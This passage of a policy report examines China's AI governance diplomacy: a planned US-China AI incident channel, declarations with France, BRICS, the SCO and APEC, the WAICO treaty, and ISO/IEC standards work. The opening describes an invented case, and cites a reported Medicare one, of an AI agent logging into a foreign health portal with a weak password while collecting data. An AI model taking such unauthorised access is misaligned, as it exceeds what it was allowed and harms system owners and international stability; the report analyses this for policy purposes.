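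Suppose instead that the portal had belonged to a Chinese province. The details that follow are invented. An American company's AI agent is collecting health statistics for a customer, finds a weak password and logs in. A technician in China sees an unknown user, connecting from an American server, reading medical records at three in the morning. The obvious explanation is American espionage, and the technician's superiors may want to retaliate. A call from Washington explaining that a commercial agent had gone wrong could prevent retaliation if it came soon enough and China believed it.

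Before anyone could make that call, the two governments would have to settle several things.

| What the channel must specify | In the invented case | What the governments have made public |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | Whether reading records is enough, or the agent must also copy or damage them | No definition |
| Who calls whom | A named office in each capital, with someone on duty at night | No agency named |
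| How soon | A deadline, and whether it runs from the break-in or from its discovery | No deadline |
| What the caller discloses | Which system the agent entered, what it took and whether it is still running | Nothing |
| When the channel opens | A starting date and a first test call | No date |

The United States and China have agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents, but few details are public. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House announcement gave no starting date and did not explain what each side would share. According to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026), the fact sheet also leaves out who will run the channel and how. In a November speech, Bessent added only that it was for serious incidents. By early December neither government had said that the channel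 was working, so it is best regarded as an agreed plan.

It might cover agents behaving in uncontrolled ways and cyberattacks by groups outside government, since Bessent said before the September summit that officials had discussed communicating about both, according to Arab48. The hypothetical break-in fits the first category. But if only serious incidents count, a breach with minor effects might not qualify, even though the misunderstanding could be far more dangerous than the breach itself. A better test might be whether the other country could mistake the event for a deliberate attack.

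The deadline has a different problem, which is that the American government can't report an incident it doesn't know about. In the Medicare case, an agent acted in June and officials learned of it in September. A rule that Washington must call Beijing within a day of learning of an incident would not have shortened that delay. For the channel to work, each country would also need a domestic rule requiring companies to report such incidents quickly, and the September texts don't mention one.

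Disclosure may be the hardest to agree on. To be believed, the American caller would probably have to hand over technical evidence, such as the agent's instructions and a log of its actions. That evidence could reveal how the company's model works and a weakness that other Chinese systems share. China would face the same choice if one of its agents entered an American network. An honest report from China might also be used to argue for tighter restrictions, since Bessent called Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous" in the CNBC interview.

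Governments have already answered these questions for nuclear accidents. China and the United States have both joined the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. It applies when a release of radioactive material may cross a border and affect another country's safety. A state must then notify the affected countries "forthwith" of the time, place, likely cause and expected spread. Each party names a contact point that is available at all hours. Radiation is easy to detect abroad, so hiding an accident is rarely worthwhile. A Swedish power station picked up the Chernobyl release before the Soviet Union admitted it. An AI agent, however, may leave only a few lines in a log file, and the country it has entered may never notice.

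Berkowitz noted that some people have compared the planned channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The 1963 link was actually a teleprinter line, and the American and Soviet agreement that created it specified the equipment and the cable route. The agreement followed the Cuban missile crisis, when messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive. Both governments had just seen how dangerous such delays could be, which may be why they settled the details within months. No comparable crisis has preceded the AI channel.

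A crisis line only helps if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, requested a call with his Chinese counterpart, who declined. China said the United States had not created the right atmosphere. American officials tend to see crisis lines as most useful when relations are bad, while China has often treated contact as dependent on good relations. In September the two countries also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A duty to answer would be worth including in both arrangements.

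## What has China agreed with other governments and regional blocs?

China has issued political declarations on AI with France and Russia, and with three groups of countries: BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO) and APEC. None appears to contain a test method, a risk threshold or a duty to report incidents, and they were followed mostly by more meetings. But they give some idea of which parts of China's position other governments will accept, and what China will accept from them.

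### France

Xi Jinping and Emmanuel Macron released a joint declaration on AI and global governance on 6 May 2024, during Xi's state visit to France and two weeks before the Seoul summit, where China endorsed nothing. The declaration has ten points, according to Global Times' *China, France release joint declaration on AI governance, agreeing to work closer* (2024). Agence Europe's *France and China want to continue their cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2024) quotes a pledge to "foster the development and safety of AI and promote appropriate international governance". Xinhua's *China, France to enhance global governance cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports what was probably the strongest promise, to take effective measures against the potential and actual risks of AI. Neither passage specifies the risks or measures, so it is hard to see how either country could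 break the promise.

China Daily reported that the text calls for respect for both sovereignty, a constant Chinese theme, and fundamental rights, a European one. The two countries also agreed to help other states, particularly developing ones, defend themselves against cyber threats, including those involving AI.

Zeng Yi, the Chinese scientist who later co-led the World Internet Conference report on frontier AI, helped draft the declaration between China and France. He said the two countries agreed on ethics, safety and governance "at a fundamental level", which laid the foundation for practical cooperation, according to Digital Watch's *China and France issued joint statement on AI governance*. Even he regarded the practical work as still to come.

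China invited France to the World AI Conference in July 2024, according to Akin Gump's *France and China Sign Joint Declaration on AI* (2024). Xi sent a special representative to Macron's AI summit in February 2025. According to the Chinese government's account, Macron told the envoy that France was willing to strengthen dialogue and cooperation with China. No joint test or working group appears to have come out of these diplomatic exchanges. France's joint tests of AI models in this period were with the network of AI safety institutes.

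### Britain, the EU, Singapore and Russia

China has discussed AI with several other governments without producing a comparable declaration on safety. The EU and China discussed it at their second High-level Digital Dialogue, in Beijing in September 2023, where the EU explained its planned AI Act. When EU and Chinese leaders met in July 2025, their only joint statement was about climate change. Singapore and China hold a regular dialogue on digital policy, mostly about moving data across borders. British and Chinese officials have also discussed AI but do not appear to have published an agreed text.

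The agreement with Russia is more explicit but has little to do with safety. In a joint statement in May 2024, ten days after the French declaration, Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed to consult regularly on AI and open-source technology and to coordinate their positions when international bodies discuss AI rules. That could matter at the UN, where the two countries often vote together, though they can do so without agreeing on how to test a model.

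### BRICS

The statement on AI governance that BRICS leaders issued at their summit in Rio de Janeiro on 6 and 7 July 2025 is the fullest of these texts, including on technical standards. The leaders wanted "interoperable standards and protocols", written by consensus, with UN agencies and standards organisations involved. Their firmest sentence on standards was "We must avoid standard setting processes being used as barriers to market entry". This is a reasonable worry, since a hypothetical $200,000 certification fee would be a minor expense for Google but could bankrupt a start-up in Addis Ababa. However, the warning covers only what the drafters of a standard should avoid.

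On safety, the leaders asked for:

- systems designed so that people can detect and prevent misuse, such as fraud and computer attacks
- independent audits to check for unfair bias
- "ultimate authority and oversight from humans".

The statement excludes military uses. It has a paragraph on artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The leaders feared that a few actors would control such systems, which could deepen inequality and make other countries dependent on them. They did not mention the risk of humans losing control of the systems, although at Bletchley China had accepted language about problems of control.

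The consultancy Trivium China thought the BRICS text closely resembled Chinese policy (*BRICS statement on global AI governance mirrors China's initiative*, 2025). Both the BRICS text and China's Initiative defend every country's right to develop AI, put the UN at the centre and favour open-source development. BRICS members also asked for access to AI's "critical components", which presumably include the chips that the United States restricts. But Brazil chaired the summit, and some passages look more Brazilian than Chinese. For example, one supports fair payment when AI developers use copyrighted work. China's Initiative has no such provision, while Brazil's Senate had passed a bill with a similar rule seven months earlier. China probably didn't have to persuade the other members of much, because most of them already wanted a larger UN role and better access to technology.

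There is little record of follow-up. In August 2023 Xi told BRICS leaders that their countries had agreed to launch a study group on AI, which he wanted to help develop governance frameworks and standards. The BRICS leaders' 2025 statement doesn't mention the group. China has also set up a China-BRICS AI Development and Cooperation Center in Shanghai, which, as its name suggests, is mainly for development. *BRICS leaders issue landmark statement on global AI governance* (Sun, 2025), an article for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, mentions the center.

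In September 2025 the BRICS foreign ministers reaffirmed that they would implement the group's AI statement (BRICS, 2025). A year later, BRICS leaders adopted a 140-point declaration in New Delhi (Ummid.com, *BRICS Declaration 2026*, 2026) and again committed to implementing the statement (Mint, *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation*, 2026). It's hard to tell what implementation would involve, because the original statement assigns no tasks and sets no deadlines. The closest thing to a checkable promise was to help get the UN's scientific panel and yearly dialogue on AI working. Both now exist, although neither started with BRICS.

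Xi made two more practical proposals in New Delhi: an open-source AI community for BRICS and a shared cloud platform, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Building them would require engineers from several countries to agree on formats and interfaces, but their main purpose is to give developing countries an alternative to expensive Western systems. A shared platform could host common safety tests, but Xi is not reported to have suggested this.

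### The SCO and ASEAN

The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's ten members include China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Iran. Their leaders met in Bishkek, Kyrgyzstan, on 1 September 2026 and adopted a declaration that Xinhua published in Chinese. In translation, its strongest sentence on AI says members do "not allow the misuse of AI technology to deliberately endanger human life and health", and also rules out using AI to damage a state's sovereignty, security or territorial integrity.

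The first part would not cover accidents such as the OpenAI agent's breach of Australia's Medicare portal, because of the word "deliberately". The second part is so broad that a government could plausibly treat a foreign chatbot's answer about a disputed border as an attack on its territorial integrity. The clause may therefore be as useful for controlling speech as for preventing accidents.

The declaration names a follow-up document, a memorandum of understanding on AI among the SCO's members. The leaders stressed "the importance of signing" it without saying whether they had already done so, but they probably had. Teslova (2026), in *SCO leaders adopt Bishkek Declaration, expand cooperation on security, trade, technology*, counted more than 20 other documents that leaders signed at the summit, including measures on developing AI. Abdymen (2026), in *Bishkek SCO Summit*, counted 28 documents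 in total and also mentioned agreements or programmes on AI. But neither source names the memorandum or describes any safety provisions, and a memorandum of this kind usually creates no legal duty.

ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, has done more on its own than with China. Its voluntary 2024 *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, which draws heavily on Singapore's earlier work, gives companies a template for assessing the risks of an AI system. In October 2024, ASEAN and China adopted a joint statement on their "digital ecosystem" that covered AI as one of several topics. China's newer offer to ASEAN is a centre for AI applications, one of six cooperation centres that Xi pledged in July 2026.

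### APEC and the Shenzhen Outlook

APEC is an unusually good test of what China can get others to agree to because China chaired it in 2026 and its 21 members, which include the United States, Japan and Australia, decide by consensus.

APEC leaders adopted the APEC AI Initiative for 2026 to 2030 in South Korea in November 2025. They promised to "encourage voluntary economy-level AI readiness and impact reviews", in which each member examines its own progress, and supported voluntary exchanges of policy and practice. The Initiative does not use the word "safety", and the only standards it mentions are living standards. Two APEC working groups will review progress each year, with a final review in 2030, but these reviews are meant for sharing information and don't measure members against a common requirement.

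China then hosted a series of meetings on the subject. APEC ministers adopted a statement on digital technologies and AI in Chengdu on 23 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *APEC ministerial meeting adopts Chengdu Statement on digital technologies, AI* (2026). A forum the next day issued a second statement, which set four priorities. One was "promoting the secure development and deployment of AI" (APEC, 2026), and the other three concerned adoption, innovation and broad participation.

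In November China went further, proposing a separate statement on the digital economy and AI at the last meeting of senior officials before the leaders arrived. The draft called for wider use of AI to improve people's lives and for action on the risks of developing the technology unsafely, according to the Egyptian outlet Sada El-Balad.

The summit produced no statement with that title. On 19 November the leaders adopted the "Shenzhen Outlook" and a statement on using emerging technologies for jobs and prosperity. 韓 (2026), in *APEC深圳峰會閉幕 領導人就亞太共同體建設提出「深圳展望」*, reports that three documents accompanied the Outlook, on trade, connectivity and innovation. The jobs statement is the one on innovation, so it may well be what China's proposal became.

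The wording seems to have been part of the problem. On the eve of adoption, Taiwan's delegation said members were still arguing over concepts and names, including "AI" and "SI", the Trump administration's preferred term, according to 聯合新聞網's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026). The delegation added that the dispute was not simply between the United States and China, and that members often negotiate APEC texts until the last minute. Still, "emerging technologies" would have let members avoid both terms.

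The Outlook itself has 23 points but says little about AI. ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) had expected AI regulation to be among the subjects China pushed hardest, but found only praise for APEC's efforts to advance discussion of it. The strongest sentence on risk only encourages members to address "deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies for malicious purposes", along with data breaches and online scams, as quoted in TASS's *APEC to combat online fraud and AI-enabled crime*. Like the SCO's sentence, it covers deliberate misuse but not accidents. City News Service's *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026) noted that the document keeps APEC's voluntary, non-binding approach.

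Any further agreement between the leaders would have been surprising. Trump repeated his opposition to global AI rules at the same session, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails 'super intelligence' while calls for caution at APEC summit*. China may also have been unwilling to spend much effort on AI when it needed consensus on trade. Xi announced $20 million for APEC projects and new cooperation bodies for digital technology, data flows, clean energy and small businesses, as 韓 reported, but none for AI safety.

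### What changes with the partner

| Text | Main emphasis | What it says about risk | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| China-France, May 2024 | Safety, international governance, rights and sovereignty | Effective measures against unnamed risks | Invitations to each other's AI events; China attended the Paris summit |
| China-Russia, May 2024 | Diplomatic coordination and open source | Little | Regular consultations agreed; results unclear |
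| BRICS, July 2025 | Access, development and a central UN role | Misuse, bias and concentration of power | Two promises to implement it |
| APEC AI Initiative, November 2025 | Growth, skills and investment | Secure and reliable adoption | Ministers met in July 2026; yearly reviews planned |
| SCO, September 2026 | Security and sovereignty | Deliberate harm to people or states | Memorandum on AI, probably signed |
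| APEC Shenzhen Outlook, November 2026 | Trade and the digital economy | Deliberate misuse, scams and data breaches | None specific to AI safety |

In its agreement with France, China put safety near the front and accepted language on fundamental rights. The reported text says much less about the cost of AI or access to computing power, which matter more to countries without large AI companies. The BRICS text puts safety at the end of a long list, after competition, data, infrastructure and jobs. The difference is one of emphasis, since the BRICS text also mentions fundamental rights and the French one includes an agreement to help developing countries with cyber defence.

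China seems to have adapted to each partner more than it pushed a single programme. This makes agreement easier, but it also means that no technical requirement carries over from one of the six texts to another, so a Chinese company trying to comply with all of them would have no shared test to run.

China's statements with France, BRICS, the SCO and APEC are not known to have led to joint technical work on safety, though the SCO memorandum could provide for some. The finding is less certain for Britain, the EU, Singapore, Russia and ASEAN, because it is based on their best-known public statements, not a systematic search of official records. Officials may also have compared methods without announcing it. The closest known example of joint technical work is Singapore's red-teaming with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which no joint declaration by the two governments appears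 to have required.

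## What does the World AI Cooperation Organization require of its members?

WAICO does not seem to give its members any legal duties on AI safety. It could in principle, because it is based on a treaty, unlike China's declarations with France, BRICS and APEC. But accounts of the agreement from China's foreign ministry, a European standards project and a telecoms body of post-Soviet states mention no duty to test AI models, report incidents or adopt a technical standard. Members support the organisation's general aims and take part in its work, which is run through a Council and a Secretariat, with headquarters in Shanghai.

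### From proposal to treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025. In the same speech, he suggested widening access to AI, cooperating more on innovation and strengthening joint governance, according to WIPO's *Global Solidarity in the AI Era*. Some observers expected a rule-making body. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* described one that would set "inclusive standards" on safety, ethics and interoperability for developing countries.

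Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping promoted the idea at the APEC summit in November 2025, and that the Chinese government said in June 2026 it was stepping up preparations. But no country formally announced that it would join until the signing ceremony on 16 July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, along with representatives of 28 other countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended.

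The whole process took less than a year, while the Council of Europe needed about five years to get from preparatory work to signatures on its AI convention. Little is public about how governments negotiated the WAICO agreement, but the speed suggests that it required nothing they found hard to accept. China proposed the organisation, hosts it and was the first to ratify the treaty, so WAICO is the clearest case of a Chinese call leading to an international institution.

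### Who signed

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July. SESEC, a project through which European standards bodies keep an expert in China, lists all 37 signatories in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
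| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

No member of the G7, the group of large rich democracies, signed, and neither did any EU country. India didn't sign either, although it belongs to both BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose other nine members all signed. Many governments that didn't sign still sent officials to Shanghai that week, since the conference that opened the next day drew officials from 102 countries and international organisations, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

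SESEC quotes a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. That looks high, since they have about 40 percent of the world's people, more than two-fifths of them in China.

For frontier AI, the absence of the United States matters more than the number of countries on the list. A safety standard adopted by all 37 would apply to Chinese developers but not to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, except when those companies sold to a member country that enforced it. WAICO also has almost no overlap with the governments that have run joint tests of AI models. Kenya is the only country on the list that was a founding member of the network of AI safety institutes, so it could link the two groups.

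Signing has not committed countries to a single bloc, however. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a group linked to the OECD. SESEC describes WAICO as the partnership's counterpart for developing countries.

### Signature, ratification and the state of the organisation

China calls every signatory a "founding member", including countries that signed two weeks after the ceremony. A country agrees to be bound only when it ratifies, so a founding member may not be bound yet.

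Only two countries are known to have ratified or accepted the agreement. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress ratified it on 6 November, and the text of the decision released by Xinhua attaches no reservation. The Russian government has accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to the Russian news agency Tatar-inform. Acceptance has the same legal effect as ratification, and some governments prefer it because it can be simpler domestically.

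Neither China's announcements nor SESEC's summary gives the number of ratifications the WAICO agreement needs to enter into force, so it is hard to judge how close it is.

In August, SESEC reported that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance. Three months later, WAICO was still not operating. On 9 November, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China's ratification showed its commitment to setting up WAICO and that China would push for it to begin operating, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Guo counted 38 founding members, one more than SESEC, but did not name the additional member.

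WAICO does not appear to have announced a secretary-general or held a Council meeting by early December. It also does not appear to have a budget, a working group or a draft standard, which is unsurprising because the Council would normally have to meet before it could approve spending or create a group to draft standards.

### What the agreement is reported to contain

The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), so it is not a UN agency, although it follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote cooperation and global governance and to ensure that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The ministry also lists "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits" among WAICO's principles, a slogan China has long used for its Belt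 and Road infrastructure programme.

SESEC's summary, which lists the copy of the agreement hosted by Digital Watch among its sources, goes further into the structure:

- The Council makes decisions, and the Secretariat carries them out.
- The Council can create subsidiary bodies and working groups as needed.
- It can also give observer status to any state outside the organisation and to intergovernmental organisations.
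- Any state can join.

These provisions govern how the organisation works. Members may well have other duties of this kind, such as paying contributions, but the Chinese ministry and SESEC do not describe the rules on voting, funding, disputes or withdrawal. This omission is only weak evidence that there are no such rules, because nearly every international organisation has them and short summaries often leave them out.

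Their silence about duties on AI itself is more informative. A requirement that China, Russia and Brazil test their most capable models before release, for example, would be a large concession. The Chinese government would have had good reason to advertise it, and analysts would have noticed it. The treaty therefore seems unlikely to contain such a duty, though it could contain a looser clause on safety.

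SESEC reports three priorities for the organization, which fit this reading. The first is to build capacity through training, joint research, technological cooperation and policy exchanges. The second is to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and to encourage them to build open-source software together. The third is to support the UN, including by implementing the Global Digital Compact.

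The first two closely match Li's 2025 suggestions on access and innovation. His third suggestion was stronger joint governance, but WAICO instead promises to help another organisation govern. China may have wanted to avoid being accused of building a rival to the UN, which for three years it has called the main channel for AI governance.

The second priority could still lead indirectly to common requirements. Suppose that Zambia's health ministry wants software to read chest X-rays, and WAICO introduces it to suppliers from China and Malaysia. The ministry needs a way to compare their products. If WAICO gave every health ministry the same checklist, including a set of X-rays and a method for counting missed cases, it would have produced something close to a technical standard. That standard would help ministries buy reliable medical software, but not determine whether a frontier model could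 help someone make a biological weapon.

### Would WAICO write standards, harmonise them or discuss them?

Accounts of the agreement differ on how prominent technical standards are. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists "harmonizing technical standards" first among WAICO's main functions. RCC brings together the communications authorities of post-Soviet states, which may have made it more alert to standards than other readers. Tehran Times' *Iran becomes a founding member of WAICO* says the agreement seeks to support developing countries in "shaping governance rules and technical standards", which could mean helping their experts take part in ISO or the ITU. SESEC lists three priorities, and standards are not among them, although they are SESEC's speciality.

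Whether WAICO discusses, harmonises or writes standards would make a practical difference. Imagine that Brazil and Malaysia both test chatbots that give medical advice. Brazil asks each chatbot 500 questions and has another AI model grade the answers. Malaysia asks 200 and has doctors grade them. If WAICO only discusses standards, officials from the two countries compare their methods, and each country keeps its own test. If it harmonises them, the two countries agree on one set of questions and one way of grading, perhaps by adopting a standard that ISO and IEC have already published. If it writes standards, its own experts draft a new test for both countries. Harmonising or writing standards could produce a technical standard in the strict sense.

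RCC's paraphrase supports the middle option, but it is second-hand, and RCC does not say which standards WAICO would harmonise. The next item on RCC's list is "interoperability of solutions", so harmonising could also mean only encouraging members to use compatible data formats.

SESEC calls the Council "the decision-making body", but that alone doesn't show that a WAICO standard would bind members. International organisations have only the powers their members give them. A Council can decide to open a training centre, appoint a secretary-general or admit an observer without creating any duty for a member's AI companies. A safety test would be only a recommendation unless a clause allowed the Council to make it compulsory or members agreed to a further treaty.

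The International Civil Aviation Organization's standards fall between recommendations and orders. A country may depart from them, but it must notify the organization of the difference. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), an essay by the Chinese international lawyer Jianyun Huang, credits this rule with the near-universal adoption of aviation standards, because other countries can see who has departed from them. A similar rule at WAICO would let Pakistan, say, skip a test as long as it told the other members. That would be fairly compatible with WAICO's respect for national sovereignty, but no account of the agreement mentions such a rule.

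### How WAICO compares with the International Atomic Energy Agency

Huang's essay, published eight days after the signing, sets out the organisation he thinks AI needs. It would write binding safety standards for high-risk uses, monitor compliance, run a system for reporting incidents and help enforce rules. It would also have a facility for evaluating frontier models and a shared pool of computing power. Huang also calls this organisation WAICO, but it is only a proposal, and it would have far more authority than anyone has reported the signed text gives WAICO. His main model for checking compliance is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites.

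| | IAEA | WAICO, as publicly described |
|---|---|---|
| Help for members | Training and equipment for medicine, farming and energy | Training, joint research and matching supply with demand |
| What it can measure | Nuclear material, with 8 kilograms of plutonium treated as roughly enough for one bomb | No quantity or AI capability named |
| Checks | On-site inspections, verification of a plant's design and environmental samples | None reported |
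| Response to a breach | Its board can report a country to the UN Security Council | None reported |
| Leading powers | China, Russia and the United States are all members | China and Russia have signed, but the United States has not |

IAEA membership requires less than the agency's reputation suggests. The founding statute, which took effect in 1957, allowed inspections mainly of projects the agency had helped or countries had asked it to check. Today's much wider inspections come largely from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, which obliges countries without nuclear weapons to accept them. Most of the agency's reactor safety standards are still voluntary unless a country has accepted the agency's help or made them part of its own law.

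So WAICO could still gain stronger powers later, despite its weak start. Huang recommends a similar path, starting with a framework treaty and adding separate protocols as countries become willing to accept more obligations. A modest first step, modeled on the IAEA's early years, would be for WAICO to attach conditions to the help it gives. For example, a government that received a hospital chatbot through WAICO might have to test it in an agreed way and share the results.

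But the nuclear system grew because the United States and the Soviet Union, the leading nuclear powers, both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. WAICO includes only one of the two leading AI powers, and most of its members want more access to the technology. Inspectors can also weigh plutonium, but there is no agreed way yet to measure an AI model's most dangerous abilities.

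### Who would benefit?

Supporters see WAICO mainly as a voice for developing countries. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," Guterres said in Shanghai, quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He argued that governing the technology could not be left to a handful of countries or companies. Wang Yi stressed equal benefits for developing countries and the need to avoid an "intelligence gap", according to 吳 in *中國成立世界人工智能合作組織29國參與 促進AI國際合作全球治理*.

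The membership and the rule that any state can join both fit this description. A small country's influence will depend on the voting rules and on who pays. Suppose each member has one vote but China provides $40 million of a $50 million budget. Dominica, with about 70,000 people, would formally be China's equal in the Council, but members would be unlikely to vote for a project that China did not want to fund. Membership also gives countries some access to Chinese developers and officials, but none to the American companies that build most of the other leading models.

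Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which defends freedom of expression, is more worried. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Slovak think tank, he argues that China is building institutions that put state control ahead of human rights. WAICO could serve this purpose without replacing other bodies, by training officials and making China's approach look normal. Its members could then promote that approach in more influential places such as the UN.

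Some of what SESEC reports supports Caster. The agreement stresses national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity", and lists only states and intergovernmental organisations as possible observers. SESEC reports no role for companies, scientists or human rights groups. Huang, by contrast, proposes an advisory council where developers and affected communities would have an equal voice with governments. But a strong commitment to sovereignty also makes it harder for WAICO to impose Chinese rules on anyone. Brazil and South Africa can join its training programmes and keep their own laws on privacy and free speech. Caster himself considers China's bid to lead AI governance more aspirational than effective so far.

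In a comment in the same collection, Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, calls WAICO mostly an "institutionalized container" for projects that China already runs with individual countries. She thinks it may be a mistake to start by treating it as a body that sets norms. She also expects it to give China a standing group of supporters at the UN and new openings for its AI companies.

Of these readings, Blablová's currently fits the evidence best. Guo's November remarks were about practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries, and the only specific projects China announced alongside the launch were the training places, cooperation centres and weather-warning system in Xi's July speech. The test will be whether WAICO does anything that China could not have done country by country, such as run a project that several other members pay for or create a common safety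 test.

Chinese standards may also spread without any decision by the Council. Chinese companies release many of their models with open weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis and the think tank Bruegel, argues in the CEIAS collection that China wants such models to become the global default, especially in countries where cost matters more than small gains in benchmark scores. Blablová thinks norms could then spread with the models and the infrastructure around them. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to "de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards".

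For example, a ministry in Tanzania might pick a free Chinese model to answer questions from farmers. Local companies would build their software around its interface, and officials who trained in Shanghai would write the next contract to require products compatible with the existing system. After a few years, switching to a different model would be expensive, even though no law requires the Chinese one.

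Formats, interfaces and habits are most of what spreads this way. Safety rules spread less reliably, because anyone who can modify a model can also weaken or remove its safeguards. The spread doesn't depend on WAICO, since developers were downloading Chinese models before it existed. García Herrero adds that companies giving away their models struggle to profit from them, and some may eventually lack the money to keep up.

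WAICO could do the most for safety by improving the models its members already use. Blablová cites studies that found some leading Chinese models easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones. A shared jailbreak test, in the main languages of the member countries, would help governments without their own laboratories. China could propose one at the first Council meeting without American agreement, and the test would affect China's own developers first.

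## Do China and other countries already share technical standards for AI?

China and other countries already share some technical standards for AI. The clearest example is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation should manage its AI. China, the United States, India and 34 European countries have adopted it with essentially the same text. Expert committees wrote it without a summit or treaty. But the shared standards mostly cover vocabulary, data and management, and none appears to include a test for whether a frontier model is dangerous.

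### How experts make an international standard

ISO and IEC do most of their AI work in a joint subcommittee called SC 42. They set it up in October 2017, and it met in Beijing the following April, according to DigiChina's *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (2018). Its members are national standards bodies, one per country, and the American body, ANSI, provides the secretariat. ISO describes the usual path of a standard:

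1. A member proposes it. The others vote over three months on whether to start, and at least five must support the work and name experts for it.
2. A working group writes drafts until its experts agree. They act independently, not as national delegates.
3. National bodies comment on a committee draft, and the experts revise it.
4. All full ISO members can vote on the next draft, again over three months. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
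5. Members vote on the final text for two months under the same rule, and ISO publishes it.

If 30 participating members vote on a draft and nobody abstains, eight votes against would block it, because that is more than a quarter. China has one vote, so it would need at least 22 other countries to pass a draft and at least seven others to block one.

The three votes take eight months, not counting drafting. That delay is manageable for a glossary, but a test of frontier models could be out of date by the time it is published.

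After publication, each national body can adopt the text unchanged, adapt it or ignore it.

### China's share of the work

By December 2025, Chinese experts had led six of SC 42's published standards and were leading five more in development, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42* puts the committee's total at 45 published standards, so China led roughly 13 percent, though the two counts may date from different months. China had over 100 registered experts in the committee, and Chinese experts chaired two of its five working groups, those on data and on computing methods.

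Most of the six standards have little to do with safety. Two are technical reports, which describe a subject without setting requirements. Three others deal with measuring how well a model classifies things, organising knowledge for computers, and data quality. The sixth, on controllability, is more relevant to frontier AI.

China has been slower to adopt SC 42's standards at home. By July 2025, China's working group on basic AI standards had adopted two key ones, on terminology and management systems, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). By December, China's plans for its own AI standards covered 344 documents.

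China's domestic policy may also make common tests less likely. Yang Lei works at the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which runs the secretariat of the Chinese committee that mirrors SC 42. He told the December meeting that China used to rely on foreign testing methods but was moving to a "closed-loop" system, with chips, models and tests all developed at home.

Chinese experts can use an international standard without adopting it. GB/T 46347-2025, a Chinese standard that grades how well an organisation manages AI risk, takes its description of the risk management process from ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard that European standards writers also use. A company could therefore reuse much of its paperwork in China and Europe, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026). But the Chinese standard has its own scoring system and its own list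 of risks, which includes "information cocoons", the narrowing of what people see online, so a European regulator could not simply accept a good score from China.

Chinese experts lead SC 42's work on ISO/IEC TS 25568, which gives guidance on the risks of generative AI. Drafters from Alibaba Cloud contributed to it and also proposed a Chinese national standard on the same subject. They planned to use the international framework in the national standard but not its technical specifications, which an Alibaba Cloud expert thought were unlikely to be directly applicable in China. Many Chinese experts wanted to publish the national version first. Chinese companies may therefore not follow the international standard, even though Chinese experts lead its development.

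### The International Telecommunication Union

China is also active in the ITU, whose members are governments, though companies can join to take part in the technical work. The ITU's standards, which it calls recommendations, are voluntary too. Its work on AI grew out of telecoms. For example, Recommendation Y.3172, from 2019, sets out how to build machine learning into mobile networks.

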